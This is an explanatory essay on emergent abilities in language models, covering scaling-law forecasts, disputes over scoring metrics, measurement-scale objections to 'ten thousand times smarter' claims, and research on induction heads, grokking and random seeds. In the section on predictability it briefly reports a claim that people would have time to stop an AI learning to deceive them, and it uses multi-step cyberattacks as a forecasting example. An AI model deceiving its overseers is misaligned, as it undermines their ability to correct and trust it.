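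Hu and colleagues could then use the smaller models to predict how the largest would perform. They forecast a success rate of 5.987% on a set of programming problems, and the true figure was 5.990%. Such a close match must be partly luck, since their forecast for the emoji quiz was too high by about a fifth. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so they were not extrapolating far.

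Their results also count against part of the Stanford argument. On five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, success grew faster and faster relative to the scaling law. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the scaling law, because the hardest step eventually holds back the whole chain. Something other than p^L must therefore have caused it. Their method works poorly on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is designed to find.

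### When only complete success counts

Even if finer scoring removes a jump, the original score may be the one that matters. Jason Wei (2023), in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and an answer of 37 is little help even though it is closer than −2.591. CSET likewise notes that a model that can almost perform a task is often not much more useful than one that can't perform it at all.

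In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares emergence to an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost nothing to near certainty. Both measurements are accurate. Barak nevertheless thinks that many of the jumps in AI are more than a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make the whole attempt fail. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, its chance of completing such a task is p^L however the task is marked, and giving partial credit would not make a partly correct solution work.

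Sinha and colleagues show how large the practical effect can be. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that completes each step with probability p = 0.99 has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one with p = 0.999 has the same chance on a task of about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes feasible tasks ten times longer. Someone who measured only single steps would think progress had nearly stopped.

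How abrupt the consequences are also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose that breaking into a computer takes ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. It completes all ten only 11% of the time, which is a low benchmark score. But if the attacker can make ten independent attempts without being noticed, the chance of at least one success is 68%, so the model is dangerous well before its score looks impressive. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the attacker needs a model that usually succeeds on the first try, and the danger rises about as steeply as the score.

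### Why a smooth curve may still be unpredictable

Many readers have drawn the much larger conclusion from the Stanford paper that nobody needs to fear being surprised by AI. Stanford HAI discussed the implications under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" and quoted Schaeffer as saying "we should be able to see it coming". Ng, citing the paper, was sure that people would have plenty of time to stop an AI that was learning to deceive them. According to CSET, the US House science committee wrote that the paper had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the underlying metrics as following a "smooth, predictable power law".

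The paper's claims became weaker between versions. In the preprint of April 2023, the Stanford researchers called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, which won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some". They also wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

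More importantly, none of their three tests used smaller models to forecast a larger one's performance; the tests explained jumps that other researchers had already found. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author, says the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when. In that sense, she says, the abilities are still unpredictable.

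Participants in a LessWrong discussion of the paper similarly argued that anyone who has already seen a steadily rising curve can find a scale that makes it a straight line, so a smooth metric chosen after the jump does not show that the jump could have been predicted. Another participant replied that partial credit is an obvious idea, not a trick invented to remove jumps, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks. This is a fair defence of the metrics, but it does not explain how a forecaster could use a smooth score to predict the first successful cyberattack.

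Making such a forecast with p^L requires knowing which steps the task involves. This is easy for addition, but Barak points out that for many real tasks nobody knows how to break the problem into simple parts, especially before anyone has solved it. CSET gives the example of an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which groups of people with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, which were then scored. It is hard to think of a simple, gradually improving measurement that would have shown in advance when a model would start to help.

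Smooth average loss also doesn't guarantee that p will rise smoothly on the tokens that matter. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss on an individual token typically stays level, drops over a short stretch of training, and then levels off again. The average is smooth because these drops happen at different times for different tokens.

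Average loss can be misleading, as GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 80% over a 13-fold increase in parameters. The formula relating accuracy to loss implies that the loss on each token of the answers fell to about an eleventh of its previous value. In the Chinchilla formula, the same increase in size reduces the penalty for having too few parameters only to about two-fifths of its previous value.

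Small errors in forecasting p also cause large errors in forecasting success. Someone who expects p to reach 0.90 on a ten-step task will predict a success rate of 35%. If p turns out to be 0.95, the true rate is 60%. Schaeffer later studied why scores like these have been hard to predict.

Still, the paper gives developers something to measure before an ability appears. If they can break a cyberattack into steps, they can track a model's progress on each step while it still fails at the whole attack, much as Fermi's team counted neutrons before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction. Ng is confident that there will be time to react, but that depends on someone having found the right steps and tested them often enough, with enough questions to detect rare successes.

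## The view that "many times more capable" has no clear meaning

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, wrote in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024) that artificial superintelligence "will be ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" and would arrive in about ten years. He still defined it that way at SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI says SoftBank's Son*. In his written message of the same day, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), he wrote only that AI will "far surpass human intelligence", without giving a figure.

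The inventor Ray Kurzweil has used even larger numbers. PC Gamer quotes him as saying "we are going to expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045", by merging people with machines. In an older Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he put the figure for 2045 at "a billion fold". The two forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand, yet it is hard to think of an observation in 2045 that would show which was right.

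Critics of such claims object to expressing gains in capability as a multiple. They can still accept that AI has improved enormously, or that it will one day surpass people. Their argument rests on a distinction between kinds of measurement, which is easiest to see with temperature.

### Why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensations, such as how loud a sound seems, can be measured. Its 19 members never agreed. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were really disagreeing about what "measurement" means. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales into four types by what we can infer from their numbers. The last column of the table below adds a claim about AI that each type would support.

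| Scale | What one can compare | Example | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | "These are two different models" |
| Ordinal | More or less | Hardness of minerals | "This model is more capable than that one" |
| Interval | Sizes of differences | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | "It improved as much this year as last year" |
| Ratio | Multiples | Length, duration, kelvins | "It is ten times as capable" |

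To identify a scale's type, Stevens asks how someone could change all its numbers without losing the information it carries. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10°C becomes 50°F and 20°C becomes 68°F. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so whether it counts as "twice as hot" depends on the scale used. Equal differences stay equal after the conversion, since going from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are both rises of 18°F.

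Multiples don't work here because zero on either scale is a convention. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so a scientist can change the size of its unit but not its zero point. In kelvins, 10°C is 283.15 and 20°C is 293.15, so the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter. Doubling a temperature in kelvins also has a physical meaning, because it roughly doubles the pressure of a gas in a sealed, rigid container.

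Statisticians have criticised Stevens's categories since he proposed them. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object in particular to using them to guide the design of statistical software. The dispute is about how to analyse data and does not affect the arithmetic of thermometers.

### What "exponential" requires

Son has also said that AI will be "exponentially smarter than all of us" (Quartz, 2026). A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same factor in every equal period. If a score doubles each year, it might go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Adding 10 to every score moves the zero and changes the series to 11, 12, 14, 18, 26, which grows by yearly factors of 1.09, 1.17, 1.29 and 1.44 instead of doubling. The yearly gains are still 1, 2, 4 and 8, so an interval scale is enough to show that progress is speeding up, and even that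 the gains double, but showing that the quantity itself doubles requires a true zero.

An ordinal scale can't even show whether progress is speeding up. In this table, score B is the number of times score A has doubled, and score C is 100 × (1 − 1/A).

| Year | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 75 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 88 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 94 |

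All three scores rank the five years in the same order. Score A grows exponentially, score B rises steadily, and score C rises more slowly as it approaches 100, as exam marks do. "AI is growing exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" can both describe the same models unless there is a reason to treat one score as the true measure of capability.

### From a test score to what people care about

Benchmark scores can be compared as multiples because they have a true zero. A model can get no questions right, and 60 correct answers is one and a half times 40. But most people care about the score as evidence of a skill, such as mathematics, and about the skill because of what a model could do with it, such as make scientific discoveries. Getting from the score to the discoveries therefore takes two inferences, one from the score to the skill and another from the skill to the discoveries.

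Test scores can usually rank people by ability, but they don't show how many times more capable one person is than another. A student who scores 60 is probably better at maths than one who scores 40 and, other things being equal, would be more useful to a physicist. The scores don't make the first student 50% better at maths, because easier questions might have produced marks of 90 and 80. A student who scores zero on a hard exam may still know some maths.

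Inferring consequences from skill can distort differences just as badly. An automatic landing system that works 99% of the time is useless to an airline, so almost all of its value comes from the last 1%. By contrast, most of the value of a program that suggests cures for an incurable disease comes from the first 1%, because the program would be extremely valuable even if only 1% of its suggestions worked.

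Football shows both difficulties. Running speed and shot power are easy to measure on ratio scales, but the best players in the world are not ten times as fast as an ordinary professional, and some are slower. Ball control and vision matter more, but they have no natural unit. Measured by trophies or earnings, the best may well be ten or a hundred times ahead. That could be because competitions give most of the rewards to whoever is slightly better, or because small advantages in several skills combine into a large one. Fans can easily recognise a great player, but the claim that someone is "ten times the footballer" is neither true nor false until somebody decides what to count.

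Sometimes both inferences are secure. Someone who runs 100 metres in 10 seconds is twice as fast as someone who takes 20, because speed is distance divided by time. Nobody has established such an exact relationship between a test score and an AI system's general capability.

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell raises a more basic doubt about tests of human ability. He defines measurement as finding the ratio between an amount of an attribute and a unit of that attribute, as when a carpenter finds that a table is 2.5 metres long. This works only if the attribute is a quantity, meaning that its amounts add up in a particular way. For instance, any two different amounts must differ by a third amount of the same attribute. A five-metre rod and a three-metre rod differ by a length of two metres, which anyone can check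 by laying rods end to end.

It is much less clear that ability works like this. If a professor is better at maths than an accountant, the difference might itself be an amount of mathematical ability, which some third person could have. Michell argues that this is a hypothesis about the world, and that psychologists should test it before they claim to measure anything. He argues that they have skipped this step since Gustav Fechner founded quantitative psychology in 1860.

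Michell holds Stevens partly responsible. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, so any test with a consistent way of producing numbers counts as measurement. Michell found 44 books that defined measurement in the psychology library of a large European university. In 39 of them the definition followed Stevens's pattern, and none of the 44 definitions resembled the one physicists use.

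The critics of "ten thousand times" therefore draw on two writers who disagreed about what measurement is, and neither supports Son's claim. Stevens accepted ratio scales in psychology and thought there was one for loudness, because experimenters had asked listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. But he regarded intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, with no defined zero.

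Michell's challenge also applies to AI, because capability indexes use statistical methods from tests of human ability. Those methods assume that capability is a quantity and then estimate how much of it each model has. The assumption may be correct. Michell accepts that temperature and density are quantities, though all the evidence is indirect, so researchers wouldn't need to add capabilities together directly, as they can with lengths. But they would need more evidence than the fact that their method produces numbers.

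### Is there only one thing to measure?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the assumption, granted so far, that capability is one thing, which people can rank even if they can't multiply it. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can be superb in some and hopeless in others. To give it a single score, someone would have to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another person could always make different but about equally reasonable choices and get a very different score.

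Suppose that a language model scores 90 out of 100 on written work and 10 on physical tasks such as clearing a table, while a person scores 40 and 80. If the two count equally, the person averages 60 and the model 50. If written work counts for three-quarters of the total, the model gets 70 and the person 50. Changing the weights changes which of them counts as more intelligent, and by how much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that without an agreed ranking, whatever is growing exponentially can't be intelligence.

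Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't combine in familiar ways. For example, an otherwise reliable image-recognition system can mislabel a photograph after researchers make changes too small for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject some critics' claim that such errors prove the system understands nothing, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody treats that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They also don't treat a language model's high IQ test score as evidence of wider abilities. Those scores may go along with wider abilities in humans, but that doesn't show they do in AI.

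This argument is much weaker when one system is better than another at everything, because every choice of weights then gives the same ranking. The point came up in the discussion of an online post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, which complained that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, had produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that AI would probably go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, so a single scale would describe the change well enough. Another tried the same request on OpenAI's o3, which got it right.

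Particular failures are a poor basis for the objection, since newer models keep overcoming them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some weaknesses to remain for as long as AI systems are built differently from us, but the objection holds even if they are wrong. A machine that beat people at every task would clearly be more intelligent than they are, but there would still be no fact about whether it was ten times or ten thousand times more intelligent.

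### What people can say without multiples

Many claims about AI require only a ranking. At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by about 2030 or 2031 (*Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). He didn't say which tasks count, but his claim doesn't require a unit of intelligence. People can often roughly compare gaps in ability, too. The gap in French between a beginner and a fluent speaker is plainly larger than the gap between two Parisian journalists, though no one could say how many times larger.

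"Ten thousand times" may also just mean "far more", and Son's prediction makes sense if read that way. But he then suggested that superintelligence could reduce traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. He was apparently applying the same factor to something people can count, which isn't justified if the factor is only a figure of speech.

Stevens himself tolerated taking averages on an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. He wrote that strictly speaking nobody should do it, but that in many cases it "leads to fruitful results", and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the scale's steps differ in size. By that standard, a researcher can reasonably use a capability score to spot patterns, provided the conclusions don't depend on its exact intervals.

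Unlike capability, the resources that go into AI have ratio scales. Training compute is a count of operations, so a hundredfold increase means the same thing to everybody. But multiplying compute by some factor doesn't improve the result by the same factor. For a model the size of Chinchilla, ten times the compute reduces loss by only about 3%, and neither figure measures how much more capable the model has become.

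A more hopeful reply is that measurement can improve. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with diamond at 10 and corundum at 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* lists later methods that put hardness on a ratio scale, and by these methods diamond is several times as hard as corundum. Temperature has a similar history. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of liquids, and alcohol and mercury thermometers gave slightly different readings. The kelvin scale, developed later from a theory of heat, doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

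AI researchers may find such a theory of capability. But the early thermometers gave only slightly different readings, which was good evidence that they were all responding to the same thing. Measures of AI differ even on whether progress is exponential or steady, and if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no single thing for them all to measure.

### The argument from scale without the multiples

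The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that AI capability is growing by enormous factors. The objection succeeds against that premise, because nobody has a scale on which the factors would mean anything. It does much less damage to the argument as a whole, which a pessimist can restate:

1. Developers are training models with far more compute than before.
2. Models trained with far more compute have acquired abilities that smaller ones lacked.
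3. Present methods cannot predict which abilities further increases will bring.
4. So present methods cannot predict the abilities of future models.

This version of the argument does not use multiples of capability. Neither does Wei and colleagues' evidence for the second premise, which compares models mainly by training compute. The third premise is as disputed as before.

Compute is an imperfect substitute because models also improve in other ways, such as by reasoning for longer before they answer. A pessimist can therefore base the argument on how far future models will be from past experience. They will do things that no earlier model has done, in situations that nobody has observed, and forecasts tend to be less reliable outside the range of the evidence behind them. Wolfram's faulty adding machines are an example, since they failed on larger numbers even though the machines themselves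 had not grown.

This second version is harder to make precise. Anyone can calculate how much more compute a planned model will use than earlier ones, but deciding how far a new task is from the old ones takes judgement. Still, this version doesn't depend on the claim that one model is some number of times more capable than another.

Dismissing "ten thousand times smarter" as absurd isn't a reason to find AI less alarming, because losing the scale also removes some reasons for calm. A forecaster who expects next year's gain in capability to match last year's needs a scale with equal intervals, just as Son needs one with a true zero. The claim that abilities grow smoothly also depends on a choice of scale, since Schaeffer and colleagues turned sudden jumps into gradual gains by changing the measure on the vertical axis. Both sides make stronger arguments when they name a task and a score that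 matters for some practical reason. If a model's chance of completing a particular cyberattack rises from 1% to 60% after a small increase in compute, that change is abrupt even without a general scale of capability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version of the objection makes prediction look even harder. They warn that people may find a strange intelligence extremely difficult to understand and measure. If a model's abilities don't come in familiar combinations, developers can infer less from its success at one task about how it will do at others.

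Yet people often make good predictions about things they can't measure on a ratio scale. Bookmakers have no unit of footballing ability, but they set useful odds on matches because they are forecasting results, which anyone can count. Son's remark about traffic accidents also concerns something countable. Any transport ministry could check whether accidents had fallen to a ten-thousandth of their present number, even though no one will ever be able to check whether a machine is ten thousand times as intelligent as a person.

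## Whether abilities still appear abruptly when measured finely

Researchers can check whether a particular ability arrives suddenly without a general scale of capability, by testing many models on one task and looking at the shape of the curve. The score has to register small improvements, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that harsh scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump. Several groups have run such tests and still found some abruptness.

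### The original jumps

Wei and colleagues gathered results from five families of language models and noted how much training compute each model had used. The table gives three of their cases. In Word in Context, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Task | Last model near chance | Next model up, above chance | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters (1.2 × 10^22 operations) | GPT-3, 13 billion (2.3 × 10^22) | 2-fold |
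| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla, 7 billion (8.5 × 10^21) | Chinchilla, 70 billion (5.6 × 10^23) | 66-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 62 billion (2.9 × 10^23) | PaLM, 540 billion (2.5 × 10^24) | 9-fold |

Only the arithmetic case comes close to showing a sudden change, and even there the 13-billion-parameter model got most sums wrong. The Chinchilla models tested on MMLU, like the Gopher models, are too far apart in size to show how quickly the ability grew.

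GPT-3 failed Word in Context at every size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later Google model, succeeded with the same basic design and about eight times the compute. But abilities don't appear at a fixed amount of compute. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks from the BIG-Bench collection on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had used less compute than either.

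Jason Wei's slides *Intuitions on language models* tally 202 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed as the models of that time grew. The examples below come from the lists he and his colleagues published in 2022.

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | 33% | Unscrambling words |
| Steady improvement | 58 | 29% | Simple arithmetic |
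| No model above chance | 45 | 22% | Sudoku |
| No correlation with size | 27 | 13% | Spelling bee |
| Worse with size | 5 | 2.5% | Recommending films |

Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by judgement, and the results aren't entirely consistent. One analysis in the paper counts a periodic table task as emergent, but the paper's lists class it as steadily improving. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 rose above chance only with PaLM, which came in just three sizes. The count is therefore good evidence that larger models had many new abilities, but weak evidence about how quickly those abilities grew. There was also no clear pattern by subject. Tasks involving analogies or social reasoning were emergent unusually often, while arithmetic and mathematics tasks, which produced some of the most famous jumps, were emergent relatively rarely.

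*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) attributes part of the dispute to the small number of models in the original charts. With many more models, abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent follow smooth S-shaped curves. This rules out a break in the curve at the resolution tested, but an S-shaped curve can still be very steep in the middle.

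### Improving without beating chance

Wei and colleagues had already tried a finer score on six of the emergent tasks, measuring the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers. This loss improved with model size even while accuracy stayed near chance, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues later described. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answers also became more probable on average, because larger models gave fewer answers a probability close to zero. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at around the model size where accuracy rose. A continuous score can therefore improve while a model gets no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

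A larger experiment found the same thing. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against loss instead of size. In three long runs of up to 3 trillion tokens each, they tested the model about every 43 billion tokens, which gave far more data points than comparing a few finished models. Models of different sizes scored much the same once they reached the same loss.

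Scores improved from the start on eight datasets, including tests of trivia, common sense and reading comprehension. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in each language. On these, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Like OpenAI's figures, this threshold can't be compared with losses measured on other text.

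Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all four options, did improve earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 by giving each option a probability of 25%:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

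A model that instead puts 70% on an option picked at random, and 10% on each of the others, averages 1.02, which is worse. It can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Above the threshold loss, Du and colleagues' models never beat 0.75, so their early gains were not evidence that they knew any answers.

This is the clearest evidence that a finer metric doesn't always remove the flat part of the curve. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because scores climbed gradually once the models passed the threshold. Du and colleagues didn't rescore the maths problems, which required an exactly correct final answer, so strict scoring may explain those two thresholds.

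### Models of the same size that differ by luck

Most of these curves are based on one training run at each size. A run starts from random parameters and goes through its data in a random order, and a number called a seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied what happens when only the seed changes.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks added the longer numbers well and the others mostly failed. As network size increased, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

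The table uses invented figures to show how this happens. Suppose a network scores 95% if it learns the method and 5% if it doesn't.

| Chance that a network learns the method | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average score rises smoothly, although no network scores 41% or 59%. A researcher who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends on luck. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose results rose almost linearly with size and another whose results jumped at a single point.

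The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring hadn't created them. There was also a real minimum size. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Some networks first succeeded at three layers, well below the size at which most did. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that a task requiring a sequence of steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out.

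Repeating the experiment on full-sized language models would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available model, and reset its final layers to random values 80 times. They trained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level at 10%. Loss on MMLU also split into groups, whereas loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

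The groups differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model that hasn't learned the format scores near zero, while one that has can get 25% by guessing. Du and colleagues found a different threshold, at which models already scoring 25% began to choose correctly. "The MMLU jump" can therefore refer to either of two changes, which a model could go through at very different times.

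Networks' results split even more cleanly in a grammar experiment. To turn "The dog that can swim does bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb, "can". Zhao and colleagues trained networks on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

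These results support part of each side's case. Individual models do jump in ability, as Wei and colleagues thought, but not all at the same size. Someone who trained hundreds of models would see gradual change. A company that trains its largest model once sees only one result, and may find an ability missing from one model and fully present in the next. However, the evidence comes from small networks and partly reset models, and nobody knows how much luck matters for the hardest abilities of the largest models.

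### What changes inside a model

The best-understood sudden change involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head's pattern sets how much each token receives from every token before it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of heads that together can continue a repeated sequence. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a pair makes the model more likely to predict "sat".

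The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "sat" carries the information that it follows "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, finds the earlier token with this record and raises the probability of "sat". This works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens that the model has never seen together. The model needs both heads, because the induction head uses the first head's record to find the right place.

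Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models during training. Early on, every model with more than one layer went through a short period when induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change made a visible bump in the loss curve. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. For large models the evidence is only correlational, so induction heads may account for less of what those models do.

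Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same kind of change behind several abilities. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. In one task, they showed a model a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and checked whether it could supply the missing one. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

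The probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, an interval that was usually less than 1% of the training run. Probability is a continuous measure, so a strict pass mark can't explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it. Doing this for 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. They had picked the heads that helped most on the same example, which makes the result somewhat less surprising, but it is still direct evidence that the lack of those attention patterns was limiting the model's performance.

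A simpler experiment shows why learning a pattern can be all or nothing. Baherwani and colleagues gave a network 16 random bits and trained it to produce 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing two of the three bits still gives only a 50% chance of producing the right output, so a network gains nothing from finding just two. Its loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped sharply each time two attention heads found the right bits for another output. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned the task almost at once, without the level stretches.

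Longer inputs make the search harder. With 32 bits instead of 16, the networks almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before an induction head appears in a simplified model grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. The timing of an abrupt change can thus follow a simple law, at least in a network small enough to analyse.

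The search may also explain why an ability that appears abruptly during training can also appear abruptly as models get larger. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model with more heads finds a useful pattern sooner because it tries more possibilities at once. If a larger and a smaller model train for the same number of steps, the larger might be the only one to find the pattern before training ends. Only the larger finished model would then have the ability, although the smaller might have acquired it with more training.

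### Late generalisation and combined skills

Another sudden change, known as grokking, happens after a network appears to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division in a number system that wraps round at 97. In this system, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained the network on half of the possible problems. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, but showed almost no ability to solve the others until 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to master them.

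The example is alarming because the training score showed no sign of the coming improvement. For most of the run, the network seemed only to have memorised the answers. But the improvement came somewhere between 100,000 and a million steps, so the experiment is better evidence that the ability appeared late than that it appeared quickly. Grokking also depends heavily on the conditions. Power and colleagues found that with more data, performance on new sums stayed closer to performance on the training sums. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and prevented it on arithmetic.

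It is unclear how often grokking happens in large language models. Du and colleagues note that pretraining usually stops well before a model has memorised its huge training text, although the model may have fully learned some patterns in it, such as addition. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps in their own experiments, where performance on the training data itself improved suddenly.

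A third mechanism requires no sudden change inside the model. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes work by Okawa and colleagues, who showed that a task can appear to emerge when it combines several smoothly improving skills. The skills' success rates multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer. Testing each skill separately reveals the gradual progress, but if one of the skills itself arrives suddenly, separate tests only show which one.

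### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Wang and colleagues found that average loss can fall smoothly even though the loss on individual tokens tends to drop in steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how such steps could add up to a scaling law. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. A piece might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. It also assumes that models learn the most useful pieces first and that each token needs only one piece.

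Suppose that the k-th most useful piece is needed for a share p_k of all tokens, where

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If learning a piece reduces the loss on its tokens from b to a, a model that has learned the first n pieces has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (the share of tokens whose piece is still missing)

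≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

With α = 1, for example, the share of tokens whose piece the model hasn't learned is about 5.8% after 10 pieces, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of pieces learned cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. Learning the hundredth piece barely changes the average, because only 0.006% of tokens need it. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the formula becomes a scaling law.

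Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 odd-or-even puzzles, some far more common than others. As they enlarged the networks, the average loss fell smoothly, but networks failed at each puzzle below a certain approximate size and solved it above that size. This shows that sudden gains can add up to a smooth scaling law when the data has the right structure, but it doesn't establish whether language has that structure.

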